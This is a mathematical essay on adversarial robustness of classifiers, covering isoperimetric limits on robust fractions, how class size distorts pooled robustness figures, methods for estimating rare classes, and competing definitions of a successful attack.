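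These limits don't carry over to the ∞-norm, which measures the largest change to any one channel. As p grows, the p-norm limit in Theorem 1 approaches 1, which is already the largest ∞-norm change possible in an image. No better general limit can exist at the sizes researchers usually test. One counterexample is a classifier that looks at a single 8-bit channel and returns one label for values up to 127 and another for higher values. If every channel can move by up to 8/255, the lower class keeps its label for values from 0 to 119, so its robust fraction is 120/128, or 94%, however large the image is. The brightness classifier performs very poorly under the same attack, because shifting all 150,528 channels by 8/255 moves their total by about 42 standard deviations.

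The ranking of the two classifiers reverses when the attacker is limited by the number of channels changed, since changing one channel is then enough to defeat the single-channel classifier. The theorem therefore can't explain why even the top networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard lose so much accuracy when every channel may shift by 8/255. That loss does not come from a limit that applies to every way of dividing the image space. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes making classifiers robust to imperceptible changes as an unsolved problem.

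### People as classifiers

A theorem about every classifier also applies to people if their judgements can be written as a function from images to labels. To define such a function, Dai and Gifford describe a person who sits in a room with a monitor and a list of labels, and gives each image one label or none. A computer stores each answer and returns it if the same image comes up again, so an image's label never changes.

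Dai and Gifford then assume that at least half of all images get no label, which seems safe if the person declines to label static. The labelled images fill at most half of the space, so Theorem 1 applies to them as a single class. A small change can therefore turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford argue that if a label stands for meaning, a tiny fluctuation can erase the meaning of most meaningful images.

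Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi earlier drew a similar conclusion about human vision in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), but their conclusion depends on the assumption that natural images come from a smooth, high-dimensional generative model, a program that turns random numbers into images. Dai and Gifford don't need this assumption because they count every image.

Dai and Gifford argue that small changes can carry meaning when they form a line drawing. This is their reply to the objection that the conclusion seems to conflict with people's ability to recognise photographs despite scratches, dust and poor printing. Their example is a sketch of a parachute, which is easy to see whether it is laid over a photograph or over random static. The number of pixels in a line across an image is proportional to n, as is the number of changes in the theorem. In an image 224 pixels wide,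 367 pixels would draw a circle about half as wide as the picture.

This reply makes the theorem believable for human labels. Static with a parachute drawn on it is a labelled image, and restoring a few hundred pixels turns it back into unlabelled static. But the argument treats all labelled images as one class, so it does not show that most pictures of cats are close to pictures of dogs. It also does not show that most static is close to something meaningful. If people would label static that contains a barely visible pattern, such images probably far outnumber clear photographs. They would lose their labels easily, while a sharp photograph of a parachute would probably stay recognisable after any change to 367 pixels.

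Line drawings also fit the 2-norm result poorly. Changing the 367 pixels of a circle from black to white in all three channels gives a perturbation with a 2-norm of about 33, far above the limit of 6.3. The attacker could meet the limit by drawing the circle at about a fifth of full contrast, but the 2-norm of even a faint line grows with the image, while the limit at high bit depth does not. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings do not necessarily meet this limit. They mention that people are especially sensitive to certain small cues, but leave the question open.

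They conclude that a vision system that agrees with people should change its answer when a small change alters what people see, which seems sound even if the comparison with line drawings is incomplete. Such a system therefore shouldn't be robust to every change of a given size. In an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a bounded change to a real image of a handwritten 3 produces a digit whose correct label is 5, but an excessively invariant classifier still returns 3. In the paper's experiments, making a network more robust to ordinary adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct label but not the network's answer.

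The theorem implies that people and networks must both have many images close to a boundary, but it does not explain why their boundaries are in different places. Dai and Gifford suggest training networks on the small changes that people notice, so that the boundaries agree more closely.

### Nearby images that are hard to find

Theorem 1 proves that an image with another label exists within a certain distance. The proof is a counting argument that doesn't construct such an image, so it gives no method of attack. About 10^3305 images differ from a given 224×224 image in exactly 634 channels. An attacker can easily see which of these to choose if the classifier is simple, but has to search if it is a neural network.

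Random changes would rarely succeed. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes classifiers that a tiny change to a data point can destabilise, although random noise is extremely unlikely to do so. The midpoint classifier is similar. Replacing 634 randomly chosen channels with random values changes the label of about 3% of the images in the lower class, whereas an attacker who chooses the channels and the values can change the label of 99.9%.

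The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the altered image looks like the original. Visibility depends on where the changes fall as well as on their size. The same number of changed channels could produce scattered dots in grass or a parachute drawn across the sky. In one example from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, a classifier labels an altered picture of an ox as a traffic light. One kind of perturbation visibly distorts the smooth sky, while another, limited to a small number of pixels, is hidden in the grass.

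The most serious limitation is that the measure counts every image equally. Nearly all members of a large class look like static, and so do nearly all of the images that lose their label. In a class that fills half of the 224-pixel space, the 1% that may survive still contains more than 10^362,000 images, so it could include every photograph ever taken.

A photograph can be the most robust member of a class with a very low robust fraction. Suppose a class consists of one photograph and every image within 1,000 channel changes of it. The photograph survives any 1,000 changes, but almost all members of the class differ from it in exactly 1,000 channels, so one more change can take them outside the class. Only about one member in 38,000 survives every possible single change, so the robust fraction at size 1 is about 0.003%.

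## Two classes of very unequal size

The dark and light classes each fill about half of the space, so their robust fractions are easy to compare. Suppose instead that the classifier still only counts white pixels, but labels a 784-pixel image "bright" if it has at least 425 of them and "ordinary" otherwise. About 1% of images are then bright and 99% are ordinary. When an attacker can flip 14 pixels, about 4% of the bright class and 92% of the ordinary class survive, compared with about 32% of each class under the even split.

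Both new classes are Hamming balls, one around the all-white image and one around the all-black image, so no other classes of these sizes could have higher robust fractions. The bright class has a low robust fraction because it is small.

### The highest robust fraction for a given share

Suppose a class makes up a share μ of all n-bit inputs, and an attacker can flip up to r bits. A member of the class fails if some input outside the class is within r flips of it. If we expand the set of inputs outside the class to include everything within r flips, the inputs we add are exactly the members that fail. By Harper's inequality, a Hamming ball grows the least of all sets of its size, so the fewest members fail when the inputs outside the class form a ball.

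Diochnos and colleagues use this argument to find how quickly an error region, the set of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with the true label, grows under attack. Their proof uses only the size of the region, so it works equally well for the inputs outside a class. They also give a version for large n, which replaces sums of binomial coefficients with a normal distribution. Rearranged for a class, it becomes:

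highest robust fraction ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − 2r/√n) / μ

Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts that fraction back into z. The number of 1s in a random n-bit string has a standard deviation of √n/2, so r flips can change that number by up to 2r/√n standard deviations.

The bright class begins 2.33 standard deviations from the average image, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. When n is 784, fourteen flips equal one standard deviation, so the robust images begin 3.33 standard deviations out. The robust images fill 0.044% of the space, which is 4.4% of the class.

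The table gives this ceiling for several shares. The numbers of flips in brackets are for 784-pixel images.

| Class share | r = 0.25√n (7 flips) | r = 0.5√n (14 flips) | r = √n (28 flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 63% |
| 90% | 87% | 68% | 26% |
| 50% | 62% | 32% | 5% |
| 10% | 37% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 24% | 4% | 0.08% |
| One in a million | 7% | 0.4% | less than 0.001% |

The approximation is close even at this image size. Exact counting gave the dark class 30.9% at 14 flips and 4.3% at 28.

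Small classes have lower ceilings because a bell curve falls more steeply farther out, so a larger proportion of a small ball lies within one standard deviation of its surface. The normal approximation assumes a fixed share and a large n, so it becomes less reliable for extremely rare classes, but a lemma in Dai and Gifford's appendix proves the same pattern for exact balls. The fraction of a ball that remains after its radius shrinks by a fixed amount never falls as the ball gets larger, so a class can't become more robust than the dark class by being rare.

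Dai and Gifford's Theorem 1 does not account for this effect of size. At 28 flips, its limit is 36% for both a 50% class and a 1% class, while the ceilings are 5% and 0.08%, respectively.

Robust fractions of classes with different shares therefore can't be compared without taking those shares into account. Suppose two classes both have a robust fraction of 4% at 14 flips, but one fills 1% of the space and the other 50%. The small class is about as robust as a class of its size can be, while the large one has an eighth of the robust images it could have. A classifier with more labels is also at a disadvantage. If ten labels divide the space equally, neither the robust fraction of any class nor the pooled fraction can exceed 11% at r = 0.5√n. With a thousand equal classes, the limit is about 2%.

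The ceiling can also expose a weak attack. If an attack with 14 flips fails on 20% of the images in a 1% class, it must have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the class's images, apart from sampling error.

### How the pooled fraction rises as one class takes over

The next table shows how the pooled robust fraction at r = 0.5√n changes as the brightness classifier's threshold moves away from the middle. Both classes remain Hamming balls, so each has the highest robust fraction possible for its size.

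| Split of the space | Large class | Small class | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 90% / 10% | 68% | 11% | 62% |
| 99% / 1% | 92% | 4% | 91% |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 100% / 0% | 100% | no members | 100% |

As the split goes from even to 99/1, the pooled fraction rises from 32% to 91%, while the small class's fraction falls from 32% to 4%. Someone who saw only the pooled column would conclude that the classifier improves steadily through the last row, where it returns the same label for every input. Training a classifier to maximize the pooled fraction therefore rewards it for sacrificing robustness on its smaller classes.

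Sampling makes the problem worse, because the pooled figure also appears more precise than the bright class's figure. With a 99/1 split, about 100 of 10,000 random images are bright. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for the pooled fraction and about 2 points for the bright class, whose robust fraction is only about 4%.

Researchers still use pooled measures. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) draws inputs uniformly from a chosen region, attacks each one and finds the proportion that are within a set distance of their adversarial example. Multiplying that proportion by the region's volume gives a "boundary volume". If the region is the whole input space, the proportion estimates one minus the pooled robust fraction. A small boundary volume could then mean that the classes are compact, or that one class fills almost all of the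 space. The paper also measures boundary volume around the training data and between training examples with different labels, which depends less on the static that dominates a uniform sample.

A pooled fraction has no universal upper limit below 100%, so Dai and Gifford's theorem excludes the one class that may fill more than half of the space. If a person is labelling the images, that class is probably the static they leave unlabelled. If they labelled only one image in a million, the pooled fraction could be close to 100% even if small changes would remove the labels from most of the labelled images.

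By the ceiling formula, a class with a share μ above one half escapes the theorem only for the first Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2 flips. After that many flips, its robust members can fill at most half of the space, and its ceiling then falls like that of a class that started at one half. For a 99% class, this takes 1.16√n flips, which agrees with the calculation by Diochnos and colleagues that an error region of 1% can grow to 50% within about 1.17√n flips. They also find that it grows to 99% within about 2.34√n flips, by which point only about 1% of a 99% class could survive.

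In 784-pixel images, the head start is 18 flips for a class that contains 90% of all images, 33 for one that contains 99%, and 67 for one that contains all but one in a million. In 224-by-224 black-and-white images, a 99% class has a head start of about 261 flips, or 0.5% of the pixels.

### A rule that requires twenty bits

Hamming balls are the best case for robustness. A rule that accepts an input only if k chosen bits are all 1 produces a much less robust pair of unequal classes. Diochnos and colleagues study these rules, called monotone conjunctions, because they are among the simplest examples in learning theory. The accepted class contains a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs, which is one in 1,048,576 when k = 20.

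An attacker can make the rule reject any accepted input by changing one of the twenty chosen bits to 0, so the robust fraction is 0 at every perturbation size. Yet if the input has 784 bits, a random flip leaves an accepted input accepted 97.4% of the time. In a Hamming ball with the same share of inputs, about 70% of the members would stay in the ball whichever single bit was flipped.

The rejected class behaves very differently, because the attacker has to change every 0 among the twenty chosen bits to 1 before the rule accepts the input. A rejected input therefore fails at r flips if it has at most r zeros in those positions. Of the 1,048,575 rejected patterns, 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,699 have one to five zeros, so about 2.1% of rejected inputs fail at five flips and 97.9% survive. At ten flips 41% survive, and at twenty none do.

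Diochnos and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an attacker can change the label of a random input:

2^(−k) × [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, r)]

For r of at least 1, this equals one minus the pooled robust fraction. The first term, C(k, 0) = 1, is the whole accepted class. At r = 5 and k = 20 the sum in brackets is 21,700, so the complete failure of the accepted class contributes less than one part in 20,000 of the total.

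Making the rule stricter improves the pooled results. With k chosen bits, the average number of flips needed to change the label, taken over all inputs, is k/2 + 2^(−k), so it rises from about 5 with ten bits to about 10 with twenty. Accepted inputs still need exactly one flip.

At five flips, the bright/ordinary classifier and the twenty-bit rule both have a pooled robust fraction of 97.9%. But 36% of the bright class survives, while none of the twenty-bit rule's accepted class does. The pooled fraction doesn't show whether a small class does as well as its size allows or fails completely.

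The rejected class is also much less robust than it could be, though this is hard to see at five flips. The rule depends on only twenty bits, so twenty flips are always enough to move an input out of the rejected class, however long the input is. With 784-bit inputs, a ball of the same size as the rejected class would keep 99.96% of its members at twenty flips.

### Classes too rare to sample

Anyone who knows the twenty-bit rule can easily sample its accepted class by setting the chosen bits to 1 and the others at random. No such method is known for a neural network, and sampling from the whole space takes about a million draws to find each member of a class that occupies 2^(−20) of it.

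One member is too few for a useful estimate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that estimating a probability of about 10^(−r) with an error of 10% takes 10^(r+2) draws, which yield about 100 hits. Here, estimating the class share alone would take about 100 million draws. The 100 members found would give the robust fraction with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and each would still need an attack or a proof.

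Often a sample contains no members of the smaller class. If a class has share μ, N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − μ)^N, which falls below 5% when μ is greater than about 3/N. Finding no members therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the share is at most about 3/N, but not that the class is empty. In an experiment by Diochnos and colleagues, samples of 7,232 inputs almost never contained an accepted input when the rule had twenty or more bits. Finding no accepted inputs in a sample of that size shows only that their share is at most about 0.04%, which is more than 400 times the true share of the twenty-bit class.

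A sample without hits gives no estimate of the robust fraction either, since there is nothing to divide by. The ceiling formula still limits it. If the share is at most 0.04%, then at r = 0.5√n the robust fraction is at most about 1.7%. We can therefore know that a nonempty class of bit strings is fragile without having seen any of its members.

### Finding rare inputs in stages

Engineers have the same problem when they assess the risk of rare failures in structures and machines. One of their solutions, multi-level splitting, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* brought this method to neural networks in 2018. The method needs a measure of how close an input is to the event. For a class, this could be the network's score for that label minus its highest score for any other label, which is above zero when the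 input belongs to the class.

The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and calculate their scores.
2. Keep the highest-scoring part, such as the top tenth, and use the lowest score in it as the new threshold.
3. Copy the kept inputs until the set is back to its original size, then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting steps that take it below the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the inputs reach the event, and multiply together the fractions that passed each threshold.

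The twenty-bit rule shows why this helps. The score is the number of chosen bits that equal 1, which averages ten for random inputs. About 13% of random inputs score at least 13, 16% of those score at least 15, and 6% of those score at least 17. The fractions for reaching 18, 19 and 20 are then 16%, 10% and 5%. The exact fractions multiply to 2^(−20), but each of the six is easy to estimate. With 10,000 inputs in each stage and 100 steps for each copy, the method evaluates the rule about five million times. If the steps are enough to make the copies independent, the error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need over 150 million draws for the same accuracy.

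The paper tested 500 properties of a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Each property should hold throughout a region of inputs. Earlier exact methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes.

Splitting also produces members of the rare class, which can then be tested for robustness. These members matter more here than the estimate of the class's share. However, they are copies of a few early survivors, moved by random steps, so if the class consists of several separate pieces, they may all come from the same one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* also adds a stopping rule, because the search would never end if the event were impossible. The method reports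 zero for any probability below a chosen threshold, so it can't distinguish an empty class from one whose share is below that threshold.

Splitting also needs a score that reflects how close an input is to the class. A program that returns only a label gives the same output for an input that just misses the class and one that is nowhere near it, so splitting cannot pick out the closer inputs and is no better than plain sampling.

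Reliability engineers still develop these methods. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines nested stages with importance sampling, which draws more samples from regions where the rare event is more likely and gives those samples less weight to compensate. It warns that too few samples in any stage can make the final estimate very inaccurate. The 2018 paper avoided importance sampling because it works poorly when inputs have many dimensions, and images have far more dimensions than most engineering problems.

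Another approach replaces estimates with guaranteed bounds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes and use a verifier to prove that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The paper uses normally distributed inputs, but the idea would also work with uniform ones.

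For one aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, the method took 47 seconds to show that the network avoids a particular unwanted output with a probability between 98.5% and 100%. That range is narrow for the common outcome but very wide for the rare one, which could have a probability of 1.5%, one in a million or zero. With nine inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. The authors acknowledge that the difficulty still grows steeply with dimension in the worst case, and a 784-pixel image has far more inputs than the networks in these tests.

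### Counting the members of a class

For some networks, a program can count the members of a class without relying on random draws to find them. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) does this for binarized networks, in which each neuron outputs a single bit. It translates the network and the property being checked into one logical formula. Each input with that property corresponds to a solution of the formula, so counting the solutions gives the number of such inputs.

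Exact counting is intractable in general, so an approximate counter is used. It adds random parity constraints, each of which requires a randomly chosen set of bits to contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. Once only a few remain, a solver can list them all, and the counter doubles their number once for each constraint to estimate the total.

With 100-bit inputs, the twenty-bit rule accepts 2^80 inputs, or about 10^24. After 76 constraints, about 16 solutions remain, and 16 × 2^76 gives the right total. The solver looks for solutions directly, so it makes little difference that only one input in a million is accepted. Baluta and colleagues found that the share of inputs being counted did not significantly affect the running time.

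They tested 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, using census records and images of handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. Their program solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. With the default settings, each answer was within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% confidence. That is too rough to compare two classes of similar size, but more than enough to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. Reducing the allowed error from 80% to 10% took up to about 26 times as long in their tests.

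Counting is less suited to the robust fraction itself. Baluta and colleagues counted the adversarial examples around individual images, and 26 of the 31 problems that ran out of time were of this kind. To count the non-robust members of a class, one could write a formula that contains two copies of the network and is satisfied by inputs that have a neighbour with a different label. The number of robust members would then be the difference between two approximate counts, one of the whole class and one of its non-robust members. If 96% of the class is not robust, a 10% error in either count is larger than the robust 4%.

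The counters have improved since then. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a counter that handles the neurons directly, without translating each one into many simple logical clauses. It also produces proofs that a separate program can check. It gave fully certified answers to 86% of their counting problems, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and was 218 times faster. During development, the checks revealed a bug in the team's solver. The method still requires binarized networks, so sampling remains the only practical option for most image classifiers.

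### Ways to report unequal classes

Several ways of reporting robust fractions keep the result for a large class from hiding the result for a small one. The table applies them to three classifiers of 784-pixel images, with an attacker who can flip five pixels.

| Figure reported | Dark / light | Bright / ordinary | Twenty-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class shares | 49% / 51% | 1% / 99% | one in a million / the rest |
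| Robust fraction of each class | 71% / 73% | 36% / 98.5% | 0% / 97.9% |
| Pooled | 72% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Worst class | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| Average with equal weights | 72% | 67% | 49% |
| Each class divided by its ceiling | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 97.9% |

Reporting each class's robust fraction alongside its share loses the least information. A reader can calculate the pooled fraction and the other summaries from these figures, and can look up the ceiling for each class. But the list does not rank classifiers, and with a thousand labels it is too long to take in. It may also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. If sampling found no members of a class, its entry should give the upper limit on its share and leave the robust fraction blank, because a zero would wrongly imply that every member fails.

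The worst class's robust fraction is a single number that a large class can't raise, but it doesn't show how much of the space that class covers. Suppose someone changes the dark/light classifier so that one particular image gets a third label. The new class's only member fails at a single flip, so the worst robust fraction drops from 71% to 0%, although the classifier has barely changed. Sampling would never find the new class, so in practice the published figure would be the worst among the classes the sample reached. Such a figure needs to be reported with a minimum class share.

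Weighting classes equally prevents the pooled fraction from approaching 100% as one class comes to contain nearly all the inputs. With two classes, the average approaches 50% if the large class becomes fully robust and the small one fully fragile, but it is also 50% if half of each class is robust. In the table, the twenty-bit rule gets 49% even though one of its classes has no robust members. Equal weights also make the result depend on how the labels are divided. Splitting a robust class into several labels while leaving a fragile one whole gives the robust images more weight, though the new boundaries also lower the robust fractions of the split classes.

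Dividing by the ceiling removes the effect of size. The bright class scores 100%, which correctly indicates that its low robust fraction comes from its size rather than its shape. But this score doesn't show that an attacker with five flips can change the label of nearly two thirds of the class's members. A user who depends on the "bright" label needs to know that, whatever the cause. A constant classifier also scores 100% on this measure.

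The ratio also overstates the robustness of very large classes. The ceiling for the rejected class of the twenty-bit rule is almost exactly 100% at five flips, so its ratio is 97.9%, which looks close to perfect. But the rule has about 21,000 failures per million inputs, roughly 4,000 times the minimum possible, which is five. For a class that fills most of the space, it is better to compare the fraction that fails with the smallest fraction that could fail.

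The ceiling formula also applies only to strings of bits, and no equally simple formula exists for images with more brightness levels. Theorem 1 still gives a limit for those images, but the limit is the same for every class share up to one half, so dividing by it would not correct for class size.

The most informative report would probably give each class's robust fraction, share and ceiling, and use the robust fraction of the worst class above a stated minimum share as the headline figure. For the bright class at 14 flips, it would list a robust fraction of 4%, a share of 1% and a ceiling of 4%. For the class that the twenty-bit rule accepts, the corresponding figures would be 0%, one in a million and 0.4%.

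## A classifier that errs on one input in a hundred

A classifier's labels divide the input space into classes, and its mistakes divide it again into correctly and wrongly labelled inputs. If the classifier is right about 99% of uniformly random inputs, its error region is the other 1% of the space. Even a region that small lies close to most of the space, so an attacker can turn most correctly labelled inputs into mistakes with fairly small changes.

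Unlike the robust fraction, an error region requires a true label for every input, including static. It also requires a decision about what counts as a successful attack.

### Three meanings of a successful attack

Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in earlier research. When an attacker changes an input x into x′, each definition compares the classifier's output for x′ with something different.

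| Definition | The attack succeeds if the output for x′ differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the classifier's output for x |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of x |
| Error region | the true label of x′ |

The robust fraction uses the prediction-change definition, and robust accuracy usually uses the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input.

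The definitions give different results in a small example. Suppose the true label of a three-bit string is "yes" if its first two bits are both 1. A classifier has learned a stricter rule and outputs "yes" only for 111, so its only mistake is 110. The attacker can flip one bit. Prediction change and corrupted instance give the same result for every input here, so they share a column.

| Input | True label | Classifier's label | Prediction change or corrupted instance | Error region |
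|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | attack fails | attack fails |
| 001 | no | no | attack fails | attack fails |
| 010 | no | no | attack fails | attack succeeds |
| 011 | no | no | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| 100 | no | no | attack fails | attack succeeds |
| 101 | no | no | attack succeeds | attack fails |
| 110 | yes | no | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| 111 | yes | yes | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |

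The attacker succeeds on half of the inputs under every definition, but not on the same half. Flipping the first bit of 011 gives 111, and the classifier's answer changes from "no" to "yes". The new answer is correct, so the attacker has not caused a mistake. Flipping the first bit of 010 gives 110, and the classifier still answers "no", which is now wrong.

If no permitted change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. If the classifier is also right about the original input, the prediction-change definition agrees with them. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions can hold for images that look the same to people. But they can't both hold for every input in a space with at least two true labels, because flipping a single bit must change the true label of some input. With a larger budget, they fail for most inputs. If two true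 labels each cover half of all n-bit strings, the ceiling formula implies that 0.5√n flips can change the true label of at least 68% of the strings.

The three definitions disagree most about a classifier that is always right. Its error region is empty, so no attack can succeed by the error-region definition, and Diochnos and colleagues set its robustness, the average distance to the error region, to infinity. By the other two definitions, an attack on a perfect classifier succeeds exactly when it changes the true label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case, in which the true label depends on whether a chosen set of positions contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Flipping any one of those positions changes the label, so a classifier that computes it perfectly fails on every input under the corrupted-instance definition,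 even if the attacker can flip only one position.

No attack can change the prediction of a classifier that always answers "no", but the classifier is wrong on every input whose true label is "yes".

Gourdeau and colleagues also choose the error-region definition, and they point out its main drawback: checking whether an attack succeeded requires the true label of the altered input, which may not be in any data set. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the label of the original. This drawback matters more for experiments than for proofs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) derives guarantees for learning algorithms that never have to calculate their own risk under attack.

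### From 1% to 99%

Theorem 4.7 in the paper by Diochnos and colleagues gives the smallest share of inputs that an attacker could turn into mistakes. It applies to uniformly random n-bit strings, whatever the classifier and the true labels are. Suppose the error region has the same number of members as a Hamming ball of radius k. Then the inputs within r flips of a mistake fill at least as much of the space as a ball of radius k + r:

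share within r flips of a mistake ≥ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k + r)] / 2^n

If the error region's size falls between those of two balls, the theorem uses the smaller ball plus part of the next layer.

The proof adds one flip at a time. R. G. Nigmatullin's 1967 version of Harper's inequality gives the minimum number of members a set of a given size can have along its inner edge. Diochnos and colleagues convert this into a minimum for the number of strings just outside the set, which one more flip brings within reach. For a ball, those strings are the next layer. Repeating the step r times gives the theorem.

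For large n, the normal approximation behind the ceiling formula gives a simpler version. To raise the share within reach of a mistake from μ to μ′, an attacker needs no more than about

r = √n × (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

flips, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For an initial error of 1%, this gives the figures mentioned earlier, 1.17√n flips for half of all inputs and 2.34√n for 99%. When n is 10,000, these are 117 and 234 flips, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 positions. Direct calculations for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits gave the same multiples of √n. For a guarantee that holds at every n, Diochnos and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives looser figures of 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

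An attacker who can use more flips on some inputs than on others can make the classifier err on every input with about 1.17√n flips on average. This matches the number needed to reach half of the inputs because, in the worst case for the attacker, the distances from inputs to the nearest error are spread almost symmetrically around their median.

Reducing the error rate increases these distances only slowly. If a classifier errs on one 10,000-bit string in a million, half of all inputs are within about 238 flips of a mistake. That error rate is ten thousand times lower than 1%, but the distance has only doubled. The distance becomes large only when mistakes are extremely rare. If the classifier is wrong about only one string, a typical input is 5,000 flips away from it.

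Under the three definitions, the attacker knows the classifier, the true labels and the distribution of inputs, and has unlimited computing power. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that finding a nearby mistake could be infeasible in practice.

### How 1% of the space can be close to the rest

The best case for the classifier is an error region shaped like a Hamming ball. For 10,000-bit strings, suppose the classifier is wrong about every string with at most 4,883 ones. This region covers nearly half of the possible counts but only about 1% of the strings. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so almost all strings are in the region or just above it. A string with 5,000 ones enters the region after 117 flips from one to zero. About 99% of strings have at most 5,117 ones, so 234 flips are enough to move any of them into the region.

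Every other arrangement of the mistakes puts at least as many inputs within reach of a mistake, and most put many more. Suppose the classifier is wrong about a randomly chosen 1% of all strings. Each string has 10,000 neighbours one flip away, and about 100 of them are misclassified. The chance that a given string has no misclassified neighbour is less than 1 in 10^43, so a single flip is enough to reach a mistake from practically every input.

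Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, explain the same effect without identifying the best shape. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for nearly all points to lie close to any set that is not very small. Suppose that for any set filling at least half of a space, more than 99% of the space lies within a distance b of it. The argument then has two steps:

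1. If less than half of the space were within b of a mistake, the remaining inputs would fill more than half. More than 99% of the space would then be within b of those inputs, which would have to include part of the 1% error region. But those inputs are all farther than b from any mistake, which is a contradiction. So at least half of the space is within b of a mistake.
2. More than 99% of the space is within b of that half, and is therefore within 2b of a mistake.

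For bit strings, b is about 1.17√n, and 2b gives the figure of 2.34√n.

The argument works in any space with this property, including strings whose entries are independent but follow different distributions, where changing a number of entries proportional to √n is again enough. Mahloujifar and colleagues also list the sphere, the normal distribution and all orderings of n objects. They leave open whether natural images have the property, and their constants are worse than those from exact isoperimetric inequalities.

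### Learning a rule with up to 100 conditions

For trained classifiers, the choice of definition can change the measured robustness severalfold. Diochnos and colleagues tested this on 100-bit strings with conjunctions, the same kind of rule as the twenty-bit rule. In each run, they used the learning algorithm FIND-S to try to recover a randomly chosen target rule from labelled random strings.

FIND-S starts with the strictest rule, which requires all 100 bits to be 1. For each sample string that the target accepts, the algorithm drops from the rule every bit that is 0 in that string, since the target cannot require that bit to be 1. Strings that the target rejects have no effect.

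Each run used 7,232 uniformly random strings, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with at least 95% probability. One figure caption gives 7,243, but the formula in the text produces 7,232. The experiment covered 30 target sizes from 1 to 100 bits, with 500 runs for each size. After each run, Diochnos and colleagues attacked 10,000 new random strings to estimate how many flips the learned rule withstood on average.

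FIND-S recovered every target of up to eight bits exactly. An 8-bit target accepts one string in 256, so a sample contains about 28 accepted strings. Each of the 92 irrelevant bits has an even chance of being 0 in each accepted string, so FIND-S almost certainly drops all 92. For targets of 20 or more bits, the samples almost never contained an accepted string, so FIND-S returned its initial 100-bit rule. That rule is still extremely accurate on random strings, because it and the target both reject nearly all of them.

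The table gives the approximate average number of flips needed for a successful attack. The corrupted-instance figures were almost identical to those for prediction change.

| Bits in the target | Bits in the learned rule | Flips by prediction change | Flips by error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | infinite |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | infinite |

With a 20-bit target, an attacker who wants to change the prediction for a typical string has to set all 100 bits to 1. About half already are, so this takes about 50 flips. An attacker who wants to cause a mistake needs to set only the 20 target bits, which takes about 10 flips. The true label is then "accept", but the learned rule still rejects the string because many of the other 80 bits are 0. The output is now wrong even though it hasn't changed, so prediction change overstates the number of flips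 needed to cause a mistake by a factor of five.

With an 8-bit target, prediction change errs in the other direction. The learned rule is perfect, but its average score is only 4 flips. The rule is also perfect for the 100-bit target, but only because FIND-S happens to start with the right answer.

The size of the disagreement depends on the learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues also tested the Swapping Algorithm, which improves a rule by adding, removing or exchanging one bit at a time. The settings in this experiment limited its rules to eight bits. For targets of 20 or more bits, all three definitions gave a robustness of about 4 flips, half the size of the learned rule. For a 20-bit target, FIND-S therefore appears more than twelve times as robust as the Swapping Algorithm by prediction change, but only about two and a half times as robust by the error-region definition.

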